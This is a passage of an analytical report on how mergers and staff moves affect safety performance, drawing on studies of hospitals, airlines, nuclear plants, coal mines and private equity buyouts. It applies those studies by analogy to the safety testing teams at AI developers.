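More recent data from the firm Zeki, reported in Fortune (2026), compare arrivals with departures among researchers and advanced engineers. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. The ratios for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A high ratio has mixed effects on institutional memory, because a company that hires 22 people for each departure keeps its experienced staff but also adds many newcomers.

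Zeki also found that 60% of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If safety testers move in the same pattern, both good methods and blind spots will spread quickly between the main developers. Two companies could then get the same reassuring result because former colleagues designed both tests with the same blind spots.

Research on AI staff in general has looked at what companies gain from such moves, not at how well people work afterwards. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most took in 73% of the AI staff who changed employer in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Companies at the centre of this network tended to have a slightly higher market value a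 year later, even after accounting for the size of their AI workforce. That helps explain why companies compete so hard for staff, but market value doesn't measure how well a company tests its models.

The previous employer seems to matter too. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) found that companies became more productive when they hired AI staff from lean firms with few layers of management. Hires from other firms brought weaker gains or none. Perhaps people from these lean, flat firms have done more of the work themselves and depend less on support staff. If so, a tester from a small evaluation company might adapt better than one from a large laboratory, although nobody has tested this.

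### How organisations forget

People who stay with an employer can also lose skills, especially if a reorganisation stops them from practising. Economists describe this with a simple formula:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the experience an organisation retains at the end of month t, q(t) is the experience it gains during that month, and λ is the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next. The organisation forgets nothing if λ is 1, and recent work counts for more than old work if λ is lower.

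In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard estimated λ from the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Workers got faster with practice, and the 112th aircraft took only about a sixth as many hours as the first. Then the hours rose again, which forgetting can explain but ordinary learning can't. Production had slowed sharply, and Lockheed had to retrain people when it picked up.

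Benkard estimated λ at about 0.96 a month. After a year without production, Lockheed would have kept 0.96¹², or about 61%, of its experience. Benkard also estimated that doubling its experience cut the labour needed for an aircraft by 35 to 40%. These estimates imply that the next aircraft after a one-year gap would take roughly 36 to 43% more labour than if Lockheed had kept all its experience.

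Suppose a safety team has 24 test campaigns' worth of experience and forgets at the same rate. The table gives its remaining experience, in campaigns, for different amounts of new work.

| Months later | No new campaigns | One every two months | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| 12 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
| 24 | 9.0 | 16.8 | 24.6 |

A team that stops testing would lose half its experience in about 17 months. With steady work, its experience settles at q/(1 − λ), which is 25 campaigns for a team that runs one a month and 12.5 for one that runs one every two months. A busy team can therefore keep its experience roughly constant indefinitely, while a team that runs fewer campaigns loses experience even if nobody leaves.

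Experience also carries over only partly to a different product. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978, and Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped with those for the older versions. If the same share of a safety team's experience applied to a new employer's models and software, a team that had run 24 campaigns would start with the equivalent of about 17.

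These numbers are only an illustration, because assembling aircraft is repetitive manual work and Benkard measured labor hours, not quality. A safety team that has forgotten something might work just as fast but miss a dangerous result. Written methods and working code can slow the forgetting, but new kinds of models can make experience useless before anyone forgets it. Lockheed's rate of forgetting may also have been unusually high, because its union contract gave senior workers first claim on vacancies, and filling one job could move as many as ten people into new positions.

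There is also evidence that organisations forget less than Benkard estimated. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, described research on strikes at the factories that made the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal, apparently because managers had worked on the production line in the meantime and retained the knowledge. This finding may apply less to OpenAI, because strikes are short, most strikers come back, and the people leaving OpenAI have often been managers.

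### Knowing who knows what

A lot of a team's knowledge is knowing whom to ask. One member remembers why the team dropped a test, another can tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, and the rest know which of them to go to. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system. It saves each member from having to learn everything, but when one leaves, the team can lose more than that person's work, because the others no longer know where to take certain questions.

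Studies of other teams support this. Kim cites research showing that when start-up founding teams and groups of inventors unexpectedly lost a member, the remaining members did considerably worse for years. Because the losses were unexpected, they are unlikely to have happened because the team was already failing. Huckman and Pisano cite work showing that experienced surgical teams can often operate with very little talking. Needing to talk less should also help a safety team, especially when it has only a few days to test a model.

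When a whole team moves, this knowledge moves with it, which may be one reason why analysts who brought colleagues did better. But the knowledge covers only the team's own members. The team still has to learn which of the new employer's engineers understand the training data, and those engineers don't yet know what the team is good at. A team used to relying on itself may be slow to ask them for help.

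### When fewer reports mean silence

Moving can also affect whether people speak up. Harvard organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in hospital units and found that the better-led units reported more of them. The most plausible explanation is that nurses in those units felt safer admitting mistakes. If so, a hospital that judged its units by their error reports would have rewarded those where nurses kept quiet about mistakes.

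The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = problems × share of problems that people report

Suppose testers at a company run into 50 problems in the year before a merger and report 80% of them, which makes 40 reports. In the year after, they run into 60 problems but report only half, which makes 30. Reports have fallen by a quarter although problems have risen by a fifth. The new managers could easily take the drop in reports as proof that the merger went well.

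The share might fall for ordinary reasons, such as testers not knowing the new managers or having heard that the buyer plans to cut staff. It can also rise, as it does when a new owner introduces stricter reporting.

To tell these cases apart, a company needs a second count of problems that doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. Outside reviewers could reread a random sample of test records and check how many of the problems they find had already been reported. If that share drops after a merger, something is wrong, but fear may not be the cause. Anthropic searched its old cybersecurity tests and found break-ins that had gone unreported because nobody had noticed them. Reviewers would have to ask the testers whether they had missed the problems or been afraid to report them, preferably without their managers present.

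### What a moved team keeps and loses

A safety team that moves together probably keeps its methods, its working habits and its sense of who is good at what. It can use these almost at once if the new employer has similar software and enough computing power. It loses its old records and its knowledge of local details, such as which monitoring alerts are usually false.

A team that changes employer also loses its standing, which may take longest to rebuild. A newcomer who asks to delay a launch to check an odd result lacks the years of good calls that would support the same request from an established tester. A powerful sponsor can make up for some of this, as Alexandr Wang may have done for Summer Yue at Meta, but only until the sponsor leaves.

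One advantage of newcomers is that they may notice faults that long-serving testers no longer see, such as a warning the testers have learned to ignore. The evidence for this is indirect. Huckman and Pisano cite two studies in which groups performed better the longer they had worked together, up to a point, and then got worse. This suggests that teams can stay together too long, but it doesn't show that adding newcomers reverses the decline.

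It also suggests that moving an entire team is a poor way to get a fresh perspective. The team will look critically at its new employer's tests but may bring its own untested assumptions, which its members are unlikely to question in one another. A mixed group of people who know the local systems and people who don't would probably do better. An employer could also ask newcomers to write down everything that looks strange in their first month, since they will be used to most of it after a few months, and require someone with authority to answer.

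## Patient safety after hospital mergers

The sale of a hospital puts its whole staff under a new owner at once, whereas surgeons and analysts usually change employers one or a few at a time. Hospitals also record deaths, infections and readmissions in much the same way every year, so researchers can study hundreds of sales together.

One of the largest studies, published in 2020 by Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues, followed 246 US hospitals that another hospital or hospital group bought between 2009 and 2013. It used difference-in-differences to compare them with 1,986 hospitals whose ownership did not change. The researchers excluded control hospitals within five miles of an acquired one, because the deal might have affected them too. The main results cover the third year after the purchase. The death and readmission figures come from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for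 people aged 65 and over.

Neither deaths nor readmissions changed significantly. Relative to the controls, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission changed by −0.03 percentage points (95% interval −0.20 to 0.14), and readmissions within 30 days of discharge changed by −0.10 points (−0.53 to 0.34). A large average effect on deaths is unlikely, because about 6.5% of patients at the control hospitals died within 30 days, and even the upper end of the interval for deaths would mean only about 2% more deaths.

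Patient satisfaction scores fell by 0.17 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.26) after the mergers, enough to take a hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. The decline grew over four years, so temporary disruption is unlikely to explain it.

The acquired hospitals also got better at standard steps in care, such as giving antibiotics promptly for pneumonia. Their score rose by 0.22 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.38) relative to the controls, but almost all of the gain came before the purchase. A buyer that compared only the years before and after would have wrongly attributed the gain to the purchase.

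### Studies that found benefit or harm

Other researchers have used similar methods and reached different conclusions. Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper (2012), in *Can governments do it better?*, studied England, where 112 of about 223 general hospitals merged between 1997 and 2006. The government arranged these mergers, but politicians tended to resist them in areas where a few votes could decide a parliamentary seat. Some hospitals therefore did not merge for reasons unrelated to their prospects, which made them better controls.

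*Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) covers rural US hospitals, many of them short of money and staff. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) is about purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies partly with borrowed money and often sell them within three to seven years. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) covers Germany, where hospitals receive fixed prices and cannot charge more after a merger.

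The table shows changes relative to control hospitals, with 95% intervals in brackets where available.

| Study | Merged or acquired hospitals / controls | Deaths | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaynor and colleagues, England | About half of all general hospitals / matched hospitals that never merged | Heart attack: stable. Stroke: higher | Longer waits, larger deficits |
| Jiang and colleagues, rural US | 172 / 266 | Six conditions, in hospital, after five years: −0.76 points (−1.35 to −0.17) | No clear change in surgical complications |
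| Kannan and colleagues, US private equity | 51 / 259 | In hospital: −0.2 points (−0.3 to −0.1). No significant change at 30 days | 4.6 more complications per 10,000 stays (2.0 to 7.2), a rise of 25% |
| Bayindir and colleagues, Germany | 125 / 821 for heart attack, 121 / 830 for stroke | Heart attack: −1.24 points (−2.04 to −0.44). Stroke: −0.43 (−1.38 to 0.53) | More hospitals with a catheter laboratory for treating blocked heart arteries |

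Reviews of the wider literature are inconclusive, and suggest that neither a merger nor a fall in the number of rivals is a good predictor of what will happen to a hospital's patients. *Impact of hospital mergers*, a systematic review from 2022, found mostly non-significant changes in deaths from heart attack and stroke. A 2024 review, *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, describes earlier work on 143 statistical links between competition and hospital results in the US, of which 35 were positive, 38 negative and 70 not significant.

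### Staff cuts and new investment

The new owner's decisions about staff and money probably explain part of the difference. At the private equity hospitals, falls rose by 27% and bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38%. The hospitals placed 16% fewer of these lines, so infections per line rose by roughly 60%. Infections after surgery doubled, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, but there were too few operations to rule out chance.

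Kannan and colleagues suspected that staff cuts affected patient safety, and later examined the cuts in a study of emergency departments and intensive care. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that the acquired hospitals cut full-time staff by 11.6% relative to controls and emergency department salary spending by 18%. Their emergency departments had 7 more deaths per 10,000 visits, on top of a previous rate of 52.

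This explanation fits intensive care less well. The hospitals cut salary spending there by 16%, yet deaths did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Emergency departments and intensive care units both transferred more patients elsewhere, so transfers alone can't explain why deaths rose only in emergency departments. Private equity ownership also doesn't seem to do the same harm everywhere. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

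In Germany, buyers seem to have added resources. Nurse staffing for heart attack patients rose in the year of the purchase and the year after, and the share of hospitals with a catheter laboratory rose by 6.6 percentage points. Bayindir and colleagues see this as a main reason for the fall in deaths, but the new laboratories probably don't explain all of it. To account for the full 1.24-point fall, each one would have had to lower its hospital's death rate by about 19 points (1.24 ÷ 0.066), when only 12.8% of heart attack patients were dying in the first place. Both estimates are uncertain, but extra staff or better routines probably helped as well.

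After the English mergers, admissions, beds and staff all fell by about 11 to 12%, so the number of patients per employee barely changed. But by the fourth year, agency staff's share of hospital spending had risen by 1.15 percentage points, or about a third. Temporary staff may be competent and still not know the hospital, and Huckman and Pisano found that heart surgeons benefited mainly from recent practice at the same hospital.

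Gaynor and colleagues did not test whether agency staff caused the worse results for stroke patients. Readmissions after stroke had also started to rise just before the mergers, and they examined many conditions and measures, so chance may have played a part. Still, there was little sign of the promised benefits. Supporters had argued that merging would help failing hospitals recover, according to the Centre for Market and Public Organisation's *NHS hospital mergers*, but the merged hospitals' deficits grew.

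### Which hospitals are bought, and by whom

A struggling hospital has more to gain from a capable buyer. Before merging, 9.4% of heart attack patients at the rural hospitals died, compared with 7.9% at the controls. Afterwards, 5.0% died, compared with 6.3% at the controls. Some of the improvement could be recovery from an unusually bad period, but that can't explain all of it, because the merged hospitals ended with a lower death rate than the controls. The larger hospital groups may have supplied specialists, equipment and written treatment plans.

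The improvement may also have come from only a few hospitals. The average number of heart attack patients treated annually at each merged hospital rose from 26 one year after merging to 35 after five years, but the median fell from 7 to 5. A minority of hospitals had evidently taken on many more patients, and those hospitals count most heavily in an average over patients. At the typical merged hospital, heart attack deaths were so rare that staff could not have told from their own figures whether the merger had helped.

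According to Miller, private equity firms tend to choose financially healthier hospitals, which can carry more debt. These hospitals have less need of rescue, and money spent repaying the new debt can't be spent on staff.

The buyer's own quality seems to matter too, though the evidence is weaker. In an exploratory analysis, Beaulieu and colleagues found that patient satisfaction fell mainly when the buyer already had poor scores. Hospitals bought by high-scoring groups did not show a matching gain. One possible explanation is that a buyer can impose its budget and staffing rules quickly, while good care depends on habits that take longer to teach.

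Closer integration may help a good buyer pass on those habits. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* (Wang, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) studied a hospital that joined NYU Langone Health and fully combined its clinical work and operations with the buyer's. The hospital's death rate was lower after three years. However, the study covers only one hospital, and the researchers work for the buyer.

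### What researchers count, and when

Conclusions about a merger's effect on safety can depend on which outcomes are measured. Falls and infections rose at hospitals bought by private equity firms, but these hospitals recorded slightly fewer deaths in hospital. They also sent 12% more patients to other hospitals and admitted slightly younger ones, and the difference in deaths was no longer significant 30 days after discharge. Anyone who looked only at deaths in hospital might have considered the purchases a success.

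Jiang and colleagues also counted only deaths in hospital. When they grouped patients by where they lived instead of where they were treated, the benefit disappeared for every condition except heart failure. The merged hospitals might have sent their sickest patients elsewhere, but that would probably have made their patient numbers fall faster after the mergers, and they did not. Alternatively, the benefit may have been real but too small to detect among all patients in the area. *The Impact of Rural Hospital Closures and Mergers on Health System Ecologies*, a 2025 review, found no studies of how rural mergers affected access to care in the surrounding area.

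Research on childbirth shows why it matters to measure safety across the wider area as well as at the merged hospital. *Hospital Mergers, Hospital Choice, and Care Quality for Pregnant Enrollees in Medicaid* covers 527,499 births paid for by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In counties with a merger, the injury rate in deliveries without instruments rose by 0.4 percentage points from 1.9%, and the share of women admitted to a hospital with neonatal intensive care fell by 7.9 percentage points from 72.2%. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that hospitals' share of Medicaid births fell by 12% after private equity firms bought them. If the women who went elsewhere gave birth at worse hospitals, the acquired hospitals' records would not show it.

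Beaulieu et al. and Kannan et al. both excluded the year of the purchase from their estimates, treating it as a transition. This is reasonable for measuring lasting effects, but it omits the months when staff are probably most confused. Some benefits also take years to appear. Deaths from heart attack fell soon after the rural mergers, while deaths from stroke and pneumonia fell significantly only by the fifth year.

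Two academic hospitals in Amsterdam adopted the same electronic record system two years before they merged their boards in June 2018, then combined departments in stages. Wissink, Schinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals*, found no change in deaths during the first 20 months, and patients' stays became about 4% shorter. Spreading out the disruption may well have helped, because staff did not have to learn new software and meet new colleagues at the same time. But the study had no control hospital, and the first 20 months covered only the early part of the staged integration, which was due to run until at least 2025.

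### How a merger can endanger patients

These statistics show whether harm rose, but seldom how it happened. *The risks to patient safety from health system expansions* (Haas, Gawande and Reynolds, 2018) focuses on how expansion can lead to harm. The project behind it included interviews with more than 70 people, mostly doctors, and identified three sources of risk: new patients, unfamiliar equipment and procedures, and new places of work. It did not study AI, so the comparisons with safety testing below are only analogies.

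When a merger changes which patients a hospital treats, existing gaps in its procedures can become dangerous. *Hospital mergers and the risk to patient safety* (Haas, Berry and Reynolds, 2018) describes an emergency department that began to see more children after its hospital joined a larger group. Doctors calculate a child's dose from weight in kilograms, but the department had no reliable way to convert from pounds, and a child received double the proper dose of an anti-seizure drug.

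Safety testers can mix up units as well when they start testing a new kind of model. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. If the new employer's threshold is 50% over ten attempts, a team used to reporting single attempts would record 20% and clear a model that is well over the limit.

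Unfamiliar equipment and procedures make routine work slower and more error-prone. After a merger, a doctor may have to find a substitute drug and the correct dose on a new list of approved medicines, or look for the correct form to order a test. *The risks to patient safety from health system expansions* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2018) explains that tasks that were once automatic then take attention away from the patient, even when staff have been trained. Similarly, a tester who has just switched to new software could spend most of a short testing period getting the runs to finish, leaving little time to read the model's answers. The tester might then mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

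People who know their job well can still struggle in a new workplace. One surgeon, called to a patient whose heart had stopped, got lost because the patient was in a separate building reachable only by a bridge. Another doctor told Haas and colleagues, "I just don't know how to get things done around here". A tester would face a similar problem if they found an alarming result the night before a launch and didn't know who could stop it.

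Staff don't always follow written safety procedures. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Susan Haas, MD, MSc* (2019), Haas describes sending a doctor to another hospital after strong assurances that nobody there would have more than three patients in active labour at once. The doctor came back having delivered 11 babies alone in 24 hours. A backup doctor's name was on the wall, but the staff did not call. An AI company that buys a testing firm could likewise wrongly assume that staff use the contact named in the firm's safety policy. The buyer would learn more by watching how the firm handles a real test.

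These stories show that such failures happen, but not how often or whether they are more common after a merger, since surgeons also get lost in hospitals that have never merged. The interviews are still compatible with the statistics. Haas and colleagues warn mainly about short-term harm, while two of the main statistical studies leave out the year of the purchase. A delayed response to one emergency would also barely change an average over thousands of patients.

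### What carries over to AI developers

The hospital evidence gives little reason to expect every takeover of an AI developer to weaken its safety testing. It is more useful to ask whether the new owner cuts or adds testing staff, whether it has tested its own models well, and how much it changes at once. For SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the number of experienced testers still at xAI a year later would probably be more informative than the change of ownership.

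A hospital can look safer if it transfers its sickest patients elsewhere. Similarly, an AI company's safety record can look better after a reorganisation because the company has stopped testing for a difficult risk or publishing reports on some of its models. Outsiders should therefore look at everything a developer releases, including models it considers too minor for a full report, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

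Merger effects that come from reduced competition are harder to generalize to AI developers. A hospital merger can leave patients with fewer hospitals to choose from and give the remaining hospitals less reason to please them, which might explain some of the fall in patient satisfaction. When a safety team moves from one AI developer to another, both companies usually keep competing.

The biggest difference is in what researchers can count. Kannan and colleagues had records of 662,095 stays at the acquired hospitals, while AI developers release a few dozen major models a year between them. Suppose testers miss a serious danger in 10% of releases, and a merger raises this to 12.5%, the same proportional increase as in complications at the private equity hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about

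7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.875) / 0.025² ≈ 2,500

releases in each of two groups, one with mergers and one without. At the pace Segreto counted in early 2026, about 46 flagship models a year, the whole industry would need more than a century to produce that many.

Some of the problems that safety evaluations miss may also never be discovered. Researchers can study hospitals using Medicare's payment records, which hospitals don't control, whereas an AI developer decides how much of the evidence to publish. The eventual harm could be much larger than in a hospital, where an error usually affects one patient, because a released model may have millions of users.

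Unlike hospitals, which can't treat the same patient twice, AI developers can keep old models with known faults and ask their testers to examine them without saying what is wrong. If a team found 80 of 100 such faults before a merger and only 65 of 100 similar ones afterwards, the drop would be larger than chance would normally produce. This test would measure only how well the team finds familiar kinds of fault, but it could reveal a decline before anyone was hurt.

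## Accident and injury rates after airline and industrial mergers

The outcome people fear most almost never happens at airlines and nuclear plants, which makes them more like AI developers than hospitals are. Enough airlines and nuclear plants have changed owners for researchers to look for an effect on safety, but the researchers usually had to count something other than disasters.

### What researchers have measured at airlines

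Very few studies seem to have measured accidents or safety violations after airline mergers. The US Government Accountability Office's *Airline Competition* (2026) considered 143 economic studies and relied on the 40 that assessed mergers with sound enough methods. Those 40 cover six US mergers completed between 2005 and 2016. But the review focused on fares, service and efficiency, so it may have left out studies of accidents. Button's *Aviation Safety and the Increase in Inter-Airline Operating Agreements* looked at safety directly in the late 1990s and found no large body of rigorous evidence on airline alliances, a looser form of merger.

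Punctuality is much easier to measure than safety. GAO reports that service, including on-time performance, generally got worse in the short run on routes where a merger left fewer competitors. Late flights are a poor measure of danger, though they may be a sign of a disorganised airline. Some delays make flying safer, such as when a captain holds a flight while a mechanic checks a warning light.

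The most relevant airline figure comes from USAir, which merged with Pacific Southwest and Piedmont in the late 1980s. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 review, reports that the rate of "pilot deviations", meaning actions that might break regulations, roughly doubled after the merger and took about five years to come down as the airlines integrated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for the review because the nuclear industry was about to go through similar changes. The USAir data came from a newspaper and cover one airline with no control group, so they can't show that the merger caused the rise. If an AI developer's error rate took as long to return to normal after a merger, the developer would release about 30 flagship models in that time at the 2026 pace.

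NRC lists three ways an airline merger could make flying more dangerous. The airlines have to combine their maintenance procedures and merge their seniority lists, which can make some pilots captains sooner, and crews have to get used to unfamiliar cockpits and rules. When Republic took over Airwest, all of Airwest's DC-9 pilots had to switch to Republic's procedures on a single day, and the result was "often confusion". Some of these problems may show up late, because merging airlines keep separate operating certificates until regulators approve a single one (FAA, *How Does That Work?*).

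### Why accident counts settle little

Suppose an airline can expect 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having none in t years is

e^(−rt)

where r is the expected number per year. Over three years, that is e^(−0.6), or 55%. If a merger doubles the risk, it is e^(−1.2), or 30%. The table gives the chances of other results.

| Accidents in three years | If the risk is unchanged | If the risk has doubled |
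|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 12% |

Someone who thought before the merger that the accident risk was equally likely to double or stay the same should, after three years without an accident, put the chance that it doubled at about 35%. A single accident in those three years would barely change their original estimate. If the risk had doubled, it would take about seven and a half years for the chance of having had no accidents to fall below 5%.

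Combining data from several mergers may still not reveal a large increase in risk. Researchers who followed six mergers for three years each would expect an average of 3.6 accidents in total if the risk stayed the same and 7.2 if it doubled. They would need to see at least eight accidents to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, so they would miss a doubling more than half the time.

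Flying was also getting safer regardless of mergers. One analysis that NRC cites found that accidents per departure fell by about 6.5% a year between 1955 and 1986. That is a drop of about 29% in five years, so an airline whose accident rate stayed level for five years after a merger would have fallen well behind the others.

Accident rates can be unreliable when they are based on only a few accidents. One study estimated that passengers on airlines founded after the US deregulated air travel in 1978 were about twelve times as likely to die as passengers on older airlines. But the new airlines had only three fatal accidents in the data, and one of the three carriers involved had years of experience flying charters. Classifying that carrier as an established airline would have changed the result substantially.

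### Counting incidents and violations instead

Researchers therefore turn to events that happen more often, such as near collisions, engine shutdowns, pilot errors and violations that inspectors find. If an airline normally has 40 pilot deviations a year, the number will usually vary by chance between about 27 and 53, so a rise to 80 would stand out within a year.

Like counts of hospital errors, these counts depend on who reports incidents and who looks for them. NRC describes flight attendants at American Airlines who aggressively reported safety violations to pressure management without striking. A merger that causes a pay dispute could therefore increase reports even if the planes were as safe as before.

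Inspection findings avoid some of that problem, but inspectors don't visit all companies equally often. In the 1990s, US inspectors checked some airlines once every several hundred departures and another every second departure, with little relation to how risky the airlines were. ValuJet had 40% more incidents than average but got about a third as many inspections as other large new airlines. A low count of violations at such an airline could mean only that it was rarely inspected.

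An incident count is also useful only if incidents become more common when disasters become more likely. This is plausible for pilot errors and engine failures, but harder to justify for a disaster whose causes have never occurred together before.

### US nuclear plants under new owners

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity on a competitive market, and some policymakers feared they would cut spending on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors.

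Hausman (2014) reports in an article for the London School of Economics that the sold nuclear plants had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events" after the sales. Initiating events are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Workers at the plants also received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because all of these events are uncommon. Other researchers had found that the same plants increased their generation by 10 percentage points after the sales, so the safety improvements did not come from running the reactors less.

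The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, so the evidence for it is not very convincing. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result only weakens the case that safety improved and is not evidence that it got worse.

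Two other limits matter more here. The sales changed both who owned the plants and how the plants earned money, so we can't isolate the effect of new ownership. Hausman also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe and had to assume that it rises and falls with the frequency of smaller events.

### Injuries after private equity buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied US companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. It compared injuries at each workplace with those at up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after. The injury counts came from an annual US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, and the main analysis left out workplaces with fewer than 100 employees.

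Before the buyouts, the workplaces that were bought out had 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the controls, or 11% to 15%. At a workplace of average size, with 448 employees, that means three or four fewer injuries a year. The rate changed little in the first year. The fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth, which makes sense if new managers need time to change how people work.

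Cohn and colleagues also looked at surprise visits by government safety inspectors, because recorded injuries could have fallen only because frightened workers stopped reporting them. The chance that an inspector found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29% relative to its earlier level, which is good evidence that the workplaces became safer. The companies did cut jobs, but mostly at workplaces where injuries were already rare, so they had not simply eliminated the dangerous work.

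Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information, watched operations more closely and concentrated on the main business. They also described small changes that reduced how often workers had to handle goods. Injuries fell less where the buyer replaced the chief executive and where it had put more debt on the company, although the researchers had debt figures for only some of the buyouts.

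Private equity looks much better here than it did in the hospital studies, where complications rose by 25%. One possible reason is that an injured worker costs the employer money directly, through lost time, fines and lawsuits, while some of the cost of an injured patient falls on others. Another is that these companies had been publicly traded. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported in an earlier draft that injuries did not fall when private equity firms bought companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to less pressure from the stock market for quick results, though they have less direct evidence for this than for the fall in injuries.

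### Coal mines bought by listed companies

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) used records from 4,257 US coal mines to test whether joining the stock market makes a company less safe. It followed individual mines as they moved between private and listed ownership, either through a purchase or because the owner listed its shares. Each mine's coal, tunnels and basic mining method stayed the same, which removes many of the usual doubts about comparing different companies.

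Federal mine inspectors judge how likely each violation is to cause an accident. When a mine came under a listed company, violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those they considered most likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average, but the exact size of the increase is doubtful because deaths are rare and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed. The listed companies also produced 13% more coal per hour of work, and violations increased mainly at the mines where productivity rose most.

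Gilje and Wittry found the effect only in years when coal prices were falling. They argue that in such years shareholders can't easily tell bad management from bad luck, so managers have a strong reason to raise output and hope that an unlikely accident doesn't happen. Private owners know their mines better and often live near them. When the government moved an inspection office further away, violations and productivity rose at the listed companies' mines but not at the private ones.

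Disclosing safety records seems to improve safety. After US law required listed companies to include mine safety records in their financial reports, their mines became safer and less productive, according to earlier work that Gilje and Wittry cite.

There is less evidence about purchases that don't take a company on or off the stock market, though most purchases are of this kind. Chlond and Germeshausen (2025) studied ordinary changes of ownership at European industrial sites and found that sites that kept operating did not change their emissions of pollutants. Emissions harm people outside the company, as a bad AI release would, but they are a routine by-product, not an accident. The OECD's *Guidance on Change of Ownership in Hazardous Facilities* says only that a new owner can manage a site's risks better or worse.

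### Why owners protect against some failures and not others

The case for expecting improvement starts with the cost of stopping. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day, and extra maintenance would remove a 2% yearly chance of a 30-day shutdown. The maintenance is worth

0.02 × 30 × $1 million = $600,000

a year to the owner. If it costs $200,000, the owner should pay for it without any prompting. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to care, which is how Hausman explains the better record of the sold plants.

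Now suppose different maintenance, also costing $200,000 a year, would remove a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. That maintenance is worth $1 million a year to society. But if the owner could lose no more than $5 billion before going bankrupt, it is worth only $50,000 a year to the owner, who will be tempted to skip it. A regulator can change this by shutting down plants that neglect such maintenance, because the owner would then lose $1 million a day. Hausman therefore warns that the US result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant that is about to close and has few future profits to protect.

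A buyer may also be better at running the business. Demirer and Karaduman (2023), in *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency*, examined five thousand ownership changes at US power plants and found that efficiency rose by about 4% within five to eight months. Productive companies tended to buy underperforming plants. The efficiency gains came sooner than the fall in injuries after private equity buyouts, which took until the second year. These are different industries, so the comparison is loose, but quick efficiency gains under a new owner don't necessarily mean that safety has improved as well.

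Debt can harm safety, as it may have done at the hospitals that private equity firms bought. NRC found that the link between poor profits and safety problems was strongest among small, unprofitable companies. Cost targets can also harm safety by making managers want more output from the same workers, as the coal mines suggest.

A merger can distract staff even when the owner has plenty of money. After Northwest Airlines merged with Republic, former Republic staff earned less than their new colleagues and resented Northwest's rules. Some removed luggage tags, disabled baggage carts and stole the ground crews' radios. Nobody suggested that they had endangered a flight, but people who are fighting over pay and procedures have less attention for an unusual instrument reading.

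These pressures can make a company better at preventing everyday injuries and worse at preventing disasters. Falls and cuts are frequent, visible and expensive for the employer, so a manager who starts counting them can soon reduce them. But a manager who cancels a precaution against a rare disaster will probably see lower costs and no accident for years. The private equity study measured only everyday injuries, so it is weak evidence about disasters.

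### The closest match for an AI developer

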